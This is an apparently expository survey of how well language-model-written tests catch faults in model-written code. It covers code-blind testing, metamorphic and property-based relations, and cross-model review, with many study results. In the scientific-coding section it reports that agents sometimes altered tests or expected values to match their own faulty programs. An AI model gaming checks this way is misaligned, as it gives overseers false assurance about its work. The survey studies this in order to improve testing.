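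Many tools also keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they discard tests that expose a fault in it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, using 145 past changes to three widely used Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted faults that each library's own tests missed, then gave a model the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. The model could revise each test for up to six turns to make it pass.

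Depending on the library, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct version. Even these were available only because the researchers kept tests that were still failing after the last revision, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. After several later changes to the library, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests, which had passed only on the faulty code, would still have failed if somebody had corrected the fault.

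### What hiding the code is worth

Konstantinou and colleagues compared tests written with and without access to faulty code, using faults that models had made. Five models wrote ten programs for each task in three benchmarks. HumanEval+ has 164 short problems, MBPP has 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 that use real software libraries. The researchers kept programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer on at least one of the benchmark's tests. They excluded programs that failed more than half of the tests, because such faults are too easy to find. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

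The models then wrote tests in new sessions from one of three inputs: the task description alone, the description with the faulty code, or the code alone. They were allowed to repair tests that did not compile, but not to change tests in response to failures. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one.

For every model, tests written from the description alone detected the most faults. Adding the code lowered the detection rate by 13.2 percentage points on average. Then removing the description lowered it by only another 1.9 points, and that difference was not statistically significant for any model. Models apparently make little use of the description when they are also given the code.

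The researchers also imitated an ordinary coding session by putting the faulty program into the conversation as if the model had just written it, then asking for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description in a fresh session.

Konstantinou and colleagues also tried three prompting methods on models that could see the code. One asked the model to summarise the code first, another to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), and the third to check its draft tests against a series of questions (chain-of-verification). The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell below the detection rate from the description alone:

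| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Step-by-step reasoning | Self-verification | Same session as the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
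| Average of the rows | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower averages: 13.4 for step-by-step reasoning and 11.7 for the coding session.) None of the prompting methods closed the gap. The largest improvement over simply showing the code was 1.5 points, and step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1-mini considerably worse.

The advantage of the suites written from the description must lie in their expected values, because size, line coverage and the number of faults triggered do not explain it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-verification and 4,374 from the description, but detected fewer faults with self-verification. Line coverage was about the same, at 96% to 99% for tests from the description and 95% to 99% for tests from the coding session. The suites written from the description often triggered the fewest faults, yet they detected the most.

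Even a vague description led to better tests than a description accompanied by faulty code. On MBPP, tests written from an altered description alone detected more than tests written from the original description and the code. The gain was 14.0 points when the description left out details, 11.6 when it used vaguer words, and 10.6 when its syntax and formatting were altered. MBPP's tasks are simple and well known, which may have helped the models fill in what was missing.

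The researchers deliberately chose hard faults, so the rates of 25% and 14% don't estimate how many faults such tests catch in general. The gap between the two rates is more useful, but it applies only when the code is wrong. In Sion and April's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services correctly every time, so the comparison used 46 faults planted in reference versions. Over five runs, or 230 chances to catch a fault, the builder's own tests caught 196. The same model in a fresh session caught 216 from the specification alone. It caught 219 when it could read the builder's correct code, though it then also received feedback on gaps in its tests.

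The fresh session's tests were more complete here. The builder had correctly tied each retry key to a user rather than a login session, but its tests never checked this. Since nobody knows beforehand whether the code is right, Sion and April let the tester read the code only after the first set of tests is frozen. The tester can then add tests but not change the old ones, a combination that caught 221.

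### Why the expected value is the weak point

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured triggering and detection separately on a much larger collection of faults. The same five models wrote 233,300 programs for four benchmarks, half of them from descriptions that researchers had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete. Comparison with the benchmarks' correct programs showed that 73,785 were faulty. Hamidi and colleagues discarded every fault that more than a quarter of the available tests triggered, then kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model, which left 6,066.

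For each faulty program, a model wrote a pool of tests. From each pool, the researchers drew 100 random suites that matched the pool's line coverage, 100 that matched its branch coverage (the share of the program's decisions that the tests try both ways), and 100 that matched its score in *mutation testing*. Mutation testing makes small artificial changes to a program, such as turning `>` into `>=`, and counts how many the tests detect.

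On average, these suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers chose the suites, but detected only 1% to 2%. The expected values therefore missed about 19 of every 20 faults that the inputs triggered. In the shop example, about a third of the suites would include an order for ten items, and nearly all of those would give $200 as the expected price.

A suite needs only one input that reaches the fault, so writing more tests makes it more likely that the suite will trigger it. But more tests can't correct a wrong expected value, as in the discount example.

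The figure of 1% to 2% may exaggerate the problem, though. Hamidi and colleagues ran their test generator, LLM-Plain, with its default settings, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues restricted its repair step to tests that did not compile. If the default step also rewrites tests that fail on the faulty program, it removes some of the tests that would have detected the fault.

To find out how much of the loss came from copying, Hamidi and colleagues removed the expected values from the tests that triggered a fault and asked the model to supply new ones from the task description, without the code. For suites chosen by mutation testing, average detection rose from about 2% to about 8%. The best result was for GPT-5-mini's faults on BigCodeBench, where detection rose from 1% to 28.6%. The original suites had triggered 77% of those faults, so even there the new expected values exposed well under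 half of the triggered faults.

For suites chosen by line or branch coverage, the reported detection rates are the same before and after the change. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged inputs, but the inputs in the mutation suites did not change either. New expected values should affect what a test detects, no matter how the researchers selected it, so these two sets of results are hard to interpret.

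Hamidi and colleagues also infer that artificial faults do not resemble the faults that models make. Earlier research had found that tests that catch artificial faults also tend to catch human programmers' mistakes. In this study, however, test suites chosen for catching artificial faults triggered no more of the models' faults than suites chosen for line coverage. The researchers did not compare the two kinds of fault directly, and they had already removed the model-made faults that were easy to trigger. Their result is still a reason for caution about detection rates based on planted faults, including those reported by Sion and April and by Charoosaei and colleagues.

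### What the same model still gets wrong

Hiding the code does not change how the model reads the specification. The models in Konstantinou and colleagues' study still missed about three-quarters of the faults when they could not see the code. The faults all came from tasks that a model had already got wrong, and a tester with similar tendencies is especially likely to get those tasks wrong too.

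In a study of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small computers that run industrial machinery, Chen and colleagues write that hiding the programs from the test author "controls information flow, not semantic independence". A controller works in repeated scans, in which it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A test lists the inputs for a series of scans and the expected outputs after each one. In their system, CycleGen, a model writes the tests from the requirements. The same model then writes five programs without seeing the tests, and the system selects the program that does best on them.

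To assess such tests, Chen and colleagues collected 192 suites that eight models wrote for 24 tasks. Of these, 138 passed the format checks and gave repeatable results on the correct program. Their predictions were right for 84% of the scans, but only 75 suites accepted the correct program in full, and the other 63 would have raised a false alarm.

The suites contained an average of about 19 predicted scans each. If each prediction had an independent 16% chance of being wrong, about 3% of the suites would have been free of errors, but 54% were. The wrong predictions must therefore have been concentrated in certain suites, which would happen if a model misread a rule or carried one wrong value from scan to scan.

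Many suites also missed faults. Chen and colleagues made 50 small changes to the correct programs for 18 of the tasks, and only 43 of the 192 suites caught any of them. However, 48 of the suites were for tasks with no planted change, so they had nothing to catch. Suites that accepted the correct program rejected an altered version in 99 of 135 trials.

Even these imperfect tests helped CycleGen choose among its five programs. Chen and colleagues compared this choice with taking the first usable program, over 2,408 combinations of task and model. Using the tests turned 49 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. In 21 cases, the system chose a faulty program over a correct one because the faulty program passed more of the tests. Either a misreading shared by the tests and the faulty program or an ordinary mistake in predicting the outputs would produce this result.

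## Metamorphic testing and how to choose the relations

Hiding the code stops a tester from copying it, but the tester still has to work out the right output for every input. Metamorphic testing avoids that step. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed using the input and output of a passing test to construct another test, aimed at errors that the first could have missed.

A tester checking a program that computes the sine of an angle x in radians may not know the sine of 1.234, but can use the rule sin(π − x) = sin x. The tester runs the program on the *source input*, 1.234, and then on the *follow-up input*, π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. The rule linking the two outputs is the *metamorphic relation*. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the program *violates* the relation and must contain a fault. For example, a program that uses only the first two terms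 of the series for the sine, x − x³/6, returns 0.921 for the first input and 0.751 for the second. Both are wrong, but the tester can find the fault without knowing that the true value is 0.944.

Satisfying the relation is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Every correct sine program satisfies it, but so do a program that always returns zero and one that returns twice the sine. Passing the test rules out only those wrong programs that would break the relation.

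In AI research, "metamorphic testing" can also mean testing the models themselves. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that do this, for example by renaming a program's variables and checking whether a model's answer about the program changes.

### Relations as a kind of property

Most programmers write example-based tests, such as checking that a sorting function turns 2, 10, 5, 4 into 2, 4, 5, 10. Anthropic, which gives this example, says that a developer who didn't think of testing an unusual case probably didn't think of it when writing the code either. *Property-based testing* instead checks a general rule, such as "the output is in ascending order", on many generated inputs.

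A property-based test combines a generator, which draws inputs that the program should accept, with an oracle, which checks whether the property holds for each one. Libraries such as Hypothesis, for Python, run the test and reduce any failing input to a smaller one that still fails. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main families of oracle. A contract oracle checks one run against a condition, a differential oracle compares the output with that of an independent implementation, and a metamorphic oracle checks a relation between two runs whose inputs differ in a known way.

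For the sorting function, "the output is in ascending order" is a contract, and "shuffling the input does not change the output" is a metamorphic relation. A function that sorts but drops duplicates satisfies both. To catch this bug, the tester needs a third rule, that the output contains exactly the same elements as the input, including duplicates.

Property tests can reveal faults that example-based tests miss. Holloway, Wang and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* that 2.8% to 15.3% of model-written programs that had passed example-based tests failed a model-written property test. The input generator supplies the unusual inputs, but the tester still has to come up with the property.

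### Deriving relations from a specification

Chen, Cheung and Yiu wrote that metamorphic testing generally requires knowledge of the problem domain, and that they had not yet fully developed a method for it. Finding relations is still the difficult part. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) says that people guess relations, mine them from existing material or crowd-source them, so the relations may be false. The paper presents optimisation as a rare exception because some relations can be proved mathematically, such as that adding a constraint to a minimisation problem can never lower its optimal value. But it also proves limits on which errors such relations can detect.

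For most programs, a tester can work through these steps:

1. Choose a change to the input whose effect the specification determines. Useful changes include reordering, scaling, adding or removing an item, splitting one input into two, and writing the same request in another form.
2. Write the effect as an equation or inequality, with the conditions under which it holds and the sentence of the specification that supports it.
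3. Try to refute the relation by working out a few cases by hand, especially at boundaries.
4. List the mistakes that a programmer would plausibly make, and check that each would break at least one relation.
5. Choose source inputs on which those mistakes would change the output, and set a tolerance for rounding error.

The shop's discount shows why the third step matters. The plausible relation "Splitting an order in two does not change the total" is false, because one order of ten items at $20 costs $190 and two orders of five cost $200 in total. "A larger order never costs less" is true with a 5% discount but would be false with a 15% discount, because nine items would cost $180 and ten only $170. A false relation produces false alarms, just as a wrong expected value does.

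Combining orders gives a valid relation. If two orders for the same item are each below ten units but total ten or more, the combined order must cost less than the two separate ones, provided the item isn't free. The faulty program, which uses `>` instead of `>=`, breaks this relation for two orders of five, because it charges $200 either way. It satisfies the relation for two orders of six, charging $228 for the combined order and $240 for the separate ones. The tester therefore also needs the fifth step, to choose orders that add up to exactly ten.

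A model can help with the fourth step. PROBE, an adversarial refinement method presented at the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, generates incorrect programs that satisfy a weak property. Each program contains an error that the property misses, which shows how to strengthen it.

### The smallest circle around three points

Suppose a function should return the radius of the smallest circle that contains three points. A faulty version returns the circumradius, the radius of the circle through all three, which is the mistake the coding agents made in Ron and colleagues' experiment.

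Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5). They form a flat triangle, and the circle whose diameter is the long side contains the third point. The correct radius is therefore 2. For a third point at (2, h), the circumradius is (h² + 4)/2h, which gives 4.25 here. The table shows what happens when a tester changes the points:

| Change to the points | What the radius should do | Correct program | Faulty program | Result for the faulty program |
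|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all three by the same amount | Stay the same | 2 → 2 | 4.25 → 4.25 | passes |
| Rotate all three together | Stay the same | 2 → 2 | 4.25 → 4.25 | passes |
| List them in a different order | Stay the same | 2 → 2 | 4.25 → 4.25 | passes |
| Double all the coordinates | Double | 2 → 4 | 4.25 → 8.5 | passes |
| Move the third point to (2, 1) | Stay the same | 2 → 2 | 4.25 → 2.5 | fails |

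The first four relations are all valid, and a careful tester might well write them first. The faulty program satisfies them because the circumcircle moves, turns and scales with its points, just as the smallest circle does. If the corners are random points in a square, about 73% of triangles are obtuse, so the fault would change the output in most runs, but these four relations would not detect it however many inputs were tested.

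The last relation works because the third point stays inside the circle on the long side, so the smallest circle doesn't change. As a property-based test in Hypothesis, it looks like this:

```python
@given(h1=floats(0.1, 2), h2=floats(0.1, 2))
def test_third_point_inside_circle(h1, h2):
    r1 = radius((0, 0), (4, 0), (2, h1))
    r2 = radius((0, 0), (4, 0), (2, h2))
    assert isclose(r1, r2)
```

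The first line is the generator, which draws two heights for the third point. The two calls are the source and follow-up runs, and the last line is the relation. The faulty program fails whenever the heights differ by more than a rounding error.

A tester who knows this relation also knows that the radius is half the long side, and could have entered 2 as the expected value. Another relation needs less knowledge, because it follows from the words "smallest" and "contains". If one triangle lies inside another, any circle that contains the outer triangle also contains the inner one, so the inner triangle's smallest circle can't be larger than the outer triangle's. Lowering the third point from (2, 1) to (2, 0.5) produces a triangle inside the original, but the faulty program's answer rises from 2.5 to 4.25.

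A different mistake would escape both of these relations. Suppose the program always returns half the longest side, which is right for flat triangles but too small when every angle is below 90 degrees. It passes the Hypothesis test, and it also passes the test with one triangle inside another, because the inner triangle's longest side is never longer than the outer triangle's. To expose the mistake, the tester can move the third point to (2, 3), outside the circle whose diameter is the long side. The true radius rises to about 2.17, but the program still returns 2.

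A relation helps only if the likely wrong algorithm breaks it. Wrong formulas often have the same symmetries as the right one, so starting from a list of likely mistakes is more productive than starting from the most familiar symmetries.

### Model-written properties as feedback

*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents Property-Generated Solver, a system in which the same model acts as both programmer and tester. The tester derives up to five properties from the task description, writes code to check them and generates 20 extra inputs. If the program violates a property, the tester sends the programmer the shortest failing input. The programmer can revise the code up to five times.

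The paper illustrates the idea with prime factorisation, where 12 should give 2, 2, 3. If a model omits repeated factors, its code may return 2, 3 and its test may also list 2, 3 as the expected value. Checking that the factors multiply to the original number exposes this mistake, because 2 × 3 is 6. The example also requires the factors to be in ascending order, but a program that returned just 12 would satisfy both rules, since neither requires the factors to be prime.

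The tester filters its checks before using them. A check must accept the correct answers in the task's public tests, and should reject wrong outputs from earlier versions of the program. The following table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks, with the best competing method for each model:

| Benchmark | Model | Direct prompting | Best competing method | Property-Generated Solver |
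|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.2 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 87.8 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | 93.3 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 56.8 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder | 59.4 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| MBPP | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | 63.8 | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 32.7 |
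| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 31.8 | 34.7 | 36.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B | 64.4 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

The system did best in every row, but it beat the best competitor by only 1.3 to 6.8 percentage points. He and colleagues also report relative gains of 23.1% to 37.3%, which cover only the problems that were hard to solve with direct prompting.

A separate comparison used LiveCodeBench problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B failed at first but could solve with feedback from the hidden tests. With feedback from the public tests alone, the model solved 46.6% of them, and adding the properties raised this to 75.9%. Over the whole benchmark, the share of programs that returned a wrong answer fell from 25.3% to 10.5%. The share that stopped with an error rose from 4.6% to 11.8%, partly because a program that breaks a property now stops instead of returning its result. Stopping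 is usually better for the user than returning a wrong answer, because the failure is visible.

He et al. argue that stating properties is easier for models than writing correct programs. On easy LiveCodeBench tasks, 82.4% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's checks were accurate, compared with 62.4% of its programs. On medium tasks the figures were 62.8% and 17.5%. On hard tasks they were 48.9% and 1.1%, so about half of the checks were still wrong. The comparison favours the checks, because a check may cover only one aspect of a task while a program has to get every aspect right.

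These gains depended on help that a team may not have. The public tests supplied correct answers for filtering the checks. The tester also saw the candidate program when it wrote the code for a check, so it could have copied a mistake from the program. The results don't show how well the same model would have done with the specification alone.

Akhond and Uddin (2025), in *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, used relations to make new tests from existing ones. Their system, CodeMetaAgent, prompts a model to reorder or swap a test's inputs, shift their values, restrict them to a subset or rewrite them algebraically. In one task, the program finds the next palindrome after each number in a list and adds the results. In an existing test, the expected total for 123, 121 and 999 is 131 + 131 + 1001. Reordering the list produces a new test with the same expected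 total.

Depending on the model and benchmark, 75.5% to 93.1% of the generated tests were correct. CodeMetaAgent could remove the wrong ones because it ran every test on a reference program, which most teams do not have. Coverage rose from 99.36% to at most 99.81% on one benchmark and from 99.43% to at most 99.76% on the other. It had little room to improve, and it does not measure whether the new tests detect more faults. The system also rewrote the task descriptions before models wrote code from them, which raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 2 to 17 percentage points. This step helps models write correct code but does not test the result.

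### Faults in ten established programs

Naziri and colleagues looked for faults in ten widely used programs from five fields. The programs included the database PostgreSQL, the compilers GCC and Clang, the remote-login program OpenSSH and the deep-learning library PyTorch. For each of 742 features, a coding agent running mainly on Claude Opus 5 read the documentation and source code, then wrote property-based tests and ran them. If a test failed and the agent judged the failure to be a false alarm, it revised the test.

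After an hour of further testing per feature, another agent sorted the failures, and the researchers checked each remaining candidate before reporting it. They filed 180 bug reports. Developers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the other 68 were still pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, and developers had fixed 23 of the 65 new ones. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 concerned wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a suitable oracle.

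The rejection rate is low because of the screening. In a separate run of the tests, two of the researchers examined 30 of 627 distinct failures and judged nine to be real faults (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%). At that rate, a team using such tests would sort through more than two false alarms for every real fault.

From a sample of 500, Naziri and colleagues estimated that 54% of the tests had contract oracles, 21.3% had metamorphic ones and 19.3% had differential ones. They did not report how many bugs each type of oracle found, so the 65 new bugs are stronger evidence for property-based testing in general than for metamorphic relations in particular.

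The metamorphic tests often came from statements in the documentation that two things are equivalent. For cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs, the manual defines the schedule `@weekly` as equivalent to `0 0 * * 0`, so both must behave the same. For the software that runs language models, where there is often no single correct response to compare with, one property was that the response to a request must not depend on which other requests the software is handling. In a test of Clang, the agent defined the same function with and without an attribute that changes only how the function receives its arguments. Both versions should have returned the same value, but the compiler crashed when an argument had type `long double`.

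A relation is useful only if the program's output reveals the behaviour in question. cronie's output does not show whether it read a line as a setting or as a job. To find out, the agent filled a file with 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then added the line. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as one more setting.

The agent took 78% of the properties from documentation and 14% from code, though for the two programs that run language models, 38% came from code. A property taken from faulty code may restate the fault. Usually, though, the agent relied on documentation that described the intended behaviour and that it had not written itself. The model had not written the programs under test either, so these results don't show how well its properties would expose mistakes in its own code.

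### Wrong solvers that pass general checks

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied agents that tested their own code. The 17 tasks involved the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it responds to forces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent systems. Of the 1,020 attempts, 926 produced a program for evaluation, and 249 of those programs were wrong even though the agents could run tests before submitting them.

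The researchers used language models to classify the weaknesses in the agents' checks. One attempt could have several:

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Failed attempts | Share of the 249 |
|---|---|---|
| Left important cases or outputs untested | 182 | 73.1% |
| Took general consistency checks as evidence of correctness | 175 | 70.3% |
| Shared an error or untested assumption with the code | 71 | 28.5% |
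| Changed the test, or the reading of its result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after the last test | 15 | 6.0% |
| Used a tolerance too loose to detect real errors | 11 | 4.4% |

Three models classified every attempt and agreed completely on 104 of them. A fourth model decided the other 145, so the counts are approximate.

Like the first four relations for the circle, the general checks were valid, but a wrong program satisfied them. One agent, running GLM-5.2, confirmed that the structure's stiffness matrix was symmetric and that the solver responded correctly when the whole structure moved without changing shape. It also checked a geometric quantity for a perfect cube. The solver passed these checks but gave wrong results when the pieces of the structure were distorted.

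In one task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material when writing the code and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. The program passed its own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five tests. In another task, the model had the correct expected value but replaced it with a calculation that matched its faulty program.

A general relation can still expose a fault that happens to break it. In an exploratory set-up, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a solver and GPT-6 Astra tested a compiled version without seeing the source code. The first solver reproduced a known solution for a uniform deformation almost perfectly. Astra tried other loads and other divisions of the structure, and its feedback led to one correction. Astra then moved the entire boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point equally. An interior point moved by the wrong amount,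 and Fable traced the error to an incorrect derivative. The corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the benchmark.

With Astra as the programmer and Fable as the tester, 79 of 85 attempts produced a correct program, compared with 75 when the roles were reversed. Hamdi and colleagues estimated an 88.8% chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed with the first arrangement and an 84.7% chance with the second, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. But the models working alone could not run or revise their code, so some of the improvement may have come from the ability to do so rather than from the separate tester. The testers also approved all 16 incorrect programs.

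Models that programmed well did not always write good tests. When the models had to write a program or a set of tests in a single response, Fable wrote correct programs in 87.1% of attempts, the highest rate of the 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Astra achieved 82.4% for programs and 82.6% for tests.

### Whether an author's own relations share its mistakes

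A metamorphic relation can still contain its author's misunderstanding, even though it has no expected value to copy. A model that reads the shop's rule as "more than 10" might state that ten items cost twice as much as five. The faulty program satisfies this relation by charging $200 and $100, while a correct program violates it by charging $190 for ten. The same model could also write the relation about combining orders so that it requires a saving only when the total exceeds ten. That relation is true, but it never tests two orders of five, so it misses the fault.

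The misunderstanding also affects which relations the author thinks of. A model that mistakes the circumcircle for the smallest circle containing the triangle is likely to check that the radius stays the same when the triangle moves, but much less likely to try moving one corner of a flat triangle. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, reliance on general checks was more than twice as common as an error shared between the checks and the code. Relations written by a program's author may therefore fail more often because they are too weak than because they are false.

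Some relations could avoid the mistake. The rule about one triangle inside another follows from the meaning of "smallest" and "contains", without any formula for the radius. A model that produces the wrong formula could still write that rule correctly, and the test would then expose the contradiction between the two. This is a reason to derive relations from the specification's wording in a fresh session, before the model has seen or chosen an algorithm.

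None of these studies measured how often that works. The 71 shared errors that Hamdi and colleagues counted mostly involved reference calculations, and their sample did not include attempts in which an agent's own checks led it to a correct program. The study by He and colleagues used one model as both programmer and tester, but it gave the tester correct answers and the code. To measure this directly, researchers could collect faulty programs and ask the model that wrote them to produce two sets of tests from the specification alone, one with expected values and one with relations. They could then compare how many faults each set detected and how many false alarms it raised.

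A team can run a smaller version of this check on its own relations by writing likely wrong programs and seeing which ones pass. These programs should not all come from the model that wrote the code, because a model that confuses the circumcircle with the smallest enclosing circle is unlikely to list that as a mistake.

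## Having a different model write the tests

A model that writes both a program and its tests may misread the task both times. Hiding the code from the model while it writes the tests doesn't correct a misreading, and neither does testing metamorphic relations. Cross-model testing has a different model write the tests. In experiments so far, the second model's tests have caught faults that the first model's tests missed. But another round of tests from the first model also catches many of these faults, so it is hard to say how much changing the model contributes.

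### When programs face their own author's tests

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how lenient self-written tests can be. They had models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B write programs and tests for problems from the contest site AtCoder. When a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs' pass rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than on the official tests. When the model supplied random inputs and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the gap was at most 5 points. For some problems that a model never solved, its programs still passed its own tests.

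Random errors in the expected outputs would have made the programs fail more often, so a higher pass rate means either the errors in the tests matched those in the programs or the inputs were too easy to trigger the faults. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because a model that has to work out each expected output may choose simpler inputs than a random generator would.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied test sets that models generate for machine translation and open-ended chat, though not for code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara for all three to translate into English. When a model also had to supply a reference translation for each text, its texts were easier to translate. A model that writes software tests and has to supply the expected values could likewise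 avoid the inputs it finds hard, which may be the ones its own code gets wrong.

Xu and colleagues also compared how each model ranked on its own test set and on those of the other two. When a separate scoring program judged the translations, models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own sets, on average. When the model also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. The smaller figures are the relevant ones for software, because software tests run without anyone judging the output. The bias was strongest in languages with little training text, so it may be weaker in popular programming languages.

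### A grid of authors and testers

A direct experiment needs several models that write programs and several that write tests. It runs every tester's suites on every author's programs, so that the results form a grid. Comparing testers on a single author's code is not enough, as these invented detection rates for two models show:

| | Model A's tests | Model B's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: faults in A's programs | 40% | 60% |
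| Case 1: faults in B's programs | 45% | 65% |
| Case 2: faults in A's programs | 40% | 60% |
| Case 2: faults in B's programs | 55% | 45% |

A team that uses A to write code would improve from 40% to 60% in both cases by switching to B's tests. In case 1, B is the better tester. It beats A by 20 points on either model's programs, so a team that uses B to write code would lose 20 points by switching to A's tests. In case 2, each model does better on the other's programs, so both teams gain from switching.

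The benefit of being different is the average detection rate in the two cells where one model tests the other's code, minus the average in the two cells where a model tests its own. In case 1 both averages are 52.5%, so the benefit is zero. In case 2 they are 57.5% and 42.5%, so the benefit is 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any constant advantage that one tester has, and any constant difference in how hard the two authors' faults are to find. The measure works poorly if the testers find nearly every fault, because both averages are then close to 100%.

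The grid also needs correct programs, since a suite that fails every program detects every fault. The experimenters need a reference they can trust to decide which programs are correct, and published benchmarks don't always supply one. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked the 460 problems in the CoderEval benchmark before using it. They removed 59 because the reference solution failed the benchmark's own tests, and another 27 because an empty or dummy function passed.

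A fair comparison gives both sides the same amount of testing. If the model that wrote the code has written one test suite and a second model adds another, the control should be two suites from the first model. Otherwise, the second model may get credit for catching faults that more tests from either model would have caught.

The grid needs far fewer test suites if the tests are code-blind, because each tester writes one suite per task and the experimenters can run it on every author's program. Code-blind testing also prevents testers from copying the code. A model that tests its own programs does so from a fresh session, so the results would help answer a question that Sion and April raise, whether a separate session is enough or the model has to change as well.

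Very few studies come close to this design. Hamdi and colleagues, for instance, paired Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra but had each model test only the other's code. The clearest examples of studies that cover more combinations are one that rotates which model writes the property-based tests and two in which models judge code they can read.

### Property tests from several models

Holloway and colleagues call their method X-PBT. Its property tests rejected 2.8% to 15.3% of programs that had passed example-based tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs for tasks from HumanEval and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. On MBPP+, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed the benchmark's private tests still failed a property test.

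These rates would be misleading if models wrote lenient properties for their own programs. Holloway and colleagues therefore had different models take turns writing the properties in a round-robin, and concluded that self-bias did not explain the rates. If models were much more lenient with their own code, changing the tester should have noticeably raised the failure rate. The round-robin therefore provides no evidence that using a different model has a large benefit.

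It does not rule one out either, because testers with similar failure rates can reject different programs. Suppose two testers each reject 5% of an author's programs. If they reject the same programs, the second tester adds nothing. If they reject entirely different ones, the two together reject 10%. A failure rate also combines real faults with false alarms. To measure what the second model adds, the experimenters would have to count the faulty programs that only its tests reject.

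In X-PBT's manual audit, 26% of the property failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A grid that relied on such a reference would count a correct property as a false alarm and penalise the tester that had found the bug.

### Ten authors and ten reviewers

Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge 2,686 Java and Python functions written by people or by the same models. The models judged the code by reading it and wrote no tests. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, still accepted half of the wrong functions.

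*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports a much larger grid, with current models that were allowed to run tests. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents change requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. They judged each result by the original developers' tests, which the agents could not see. For each agent, they collected 109 wrong programs that it had submitted as finished and matched each with a correct program that the same agent had written for the same request on another attempt.

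Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs, one at a time, without knowing who had written them. Reviewers could read the code and write and run tests before accepting or rejecting it. The table gives averages over all ten authors. The last column counts the pairs in which the reviewer's own tests failed the wrong program and passed the correct one:

| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right | Pairs its tests told apart |
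|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
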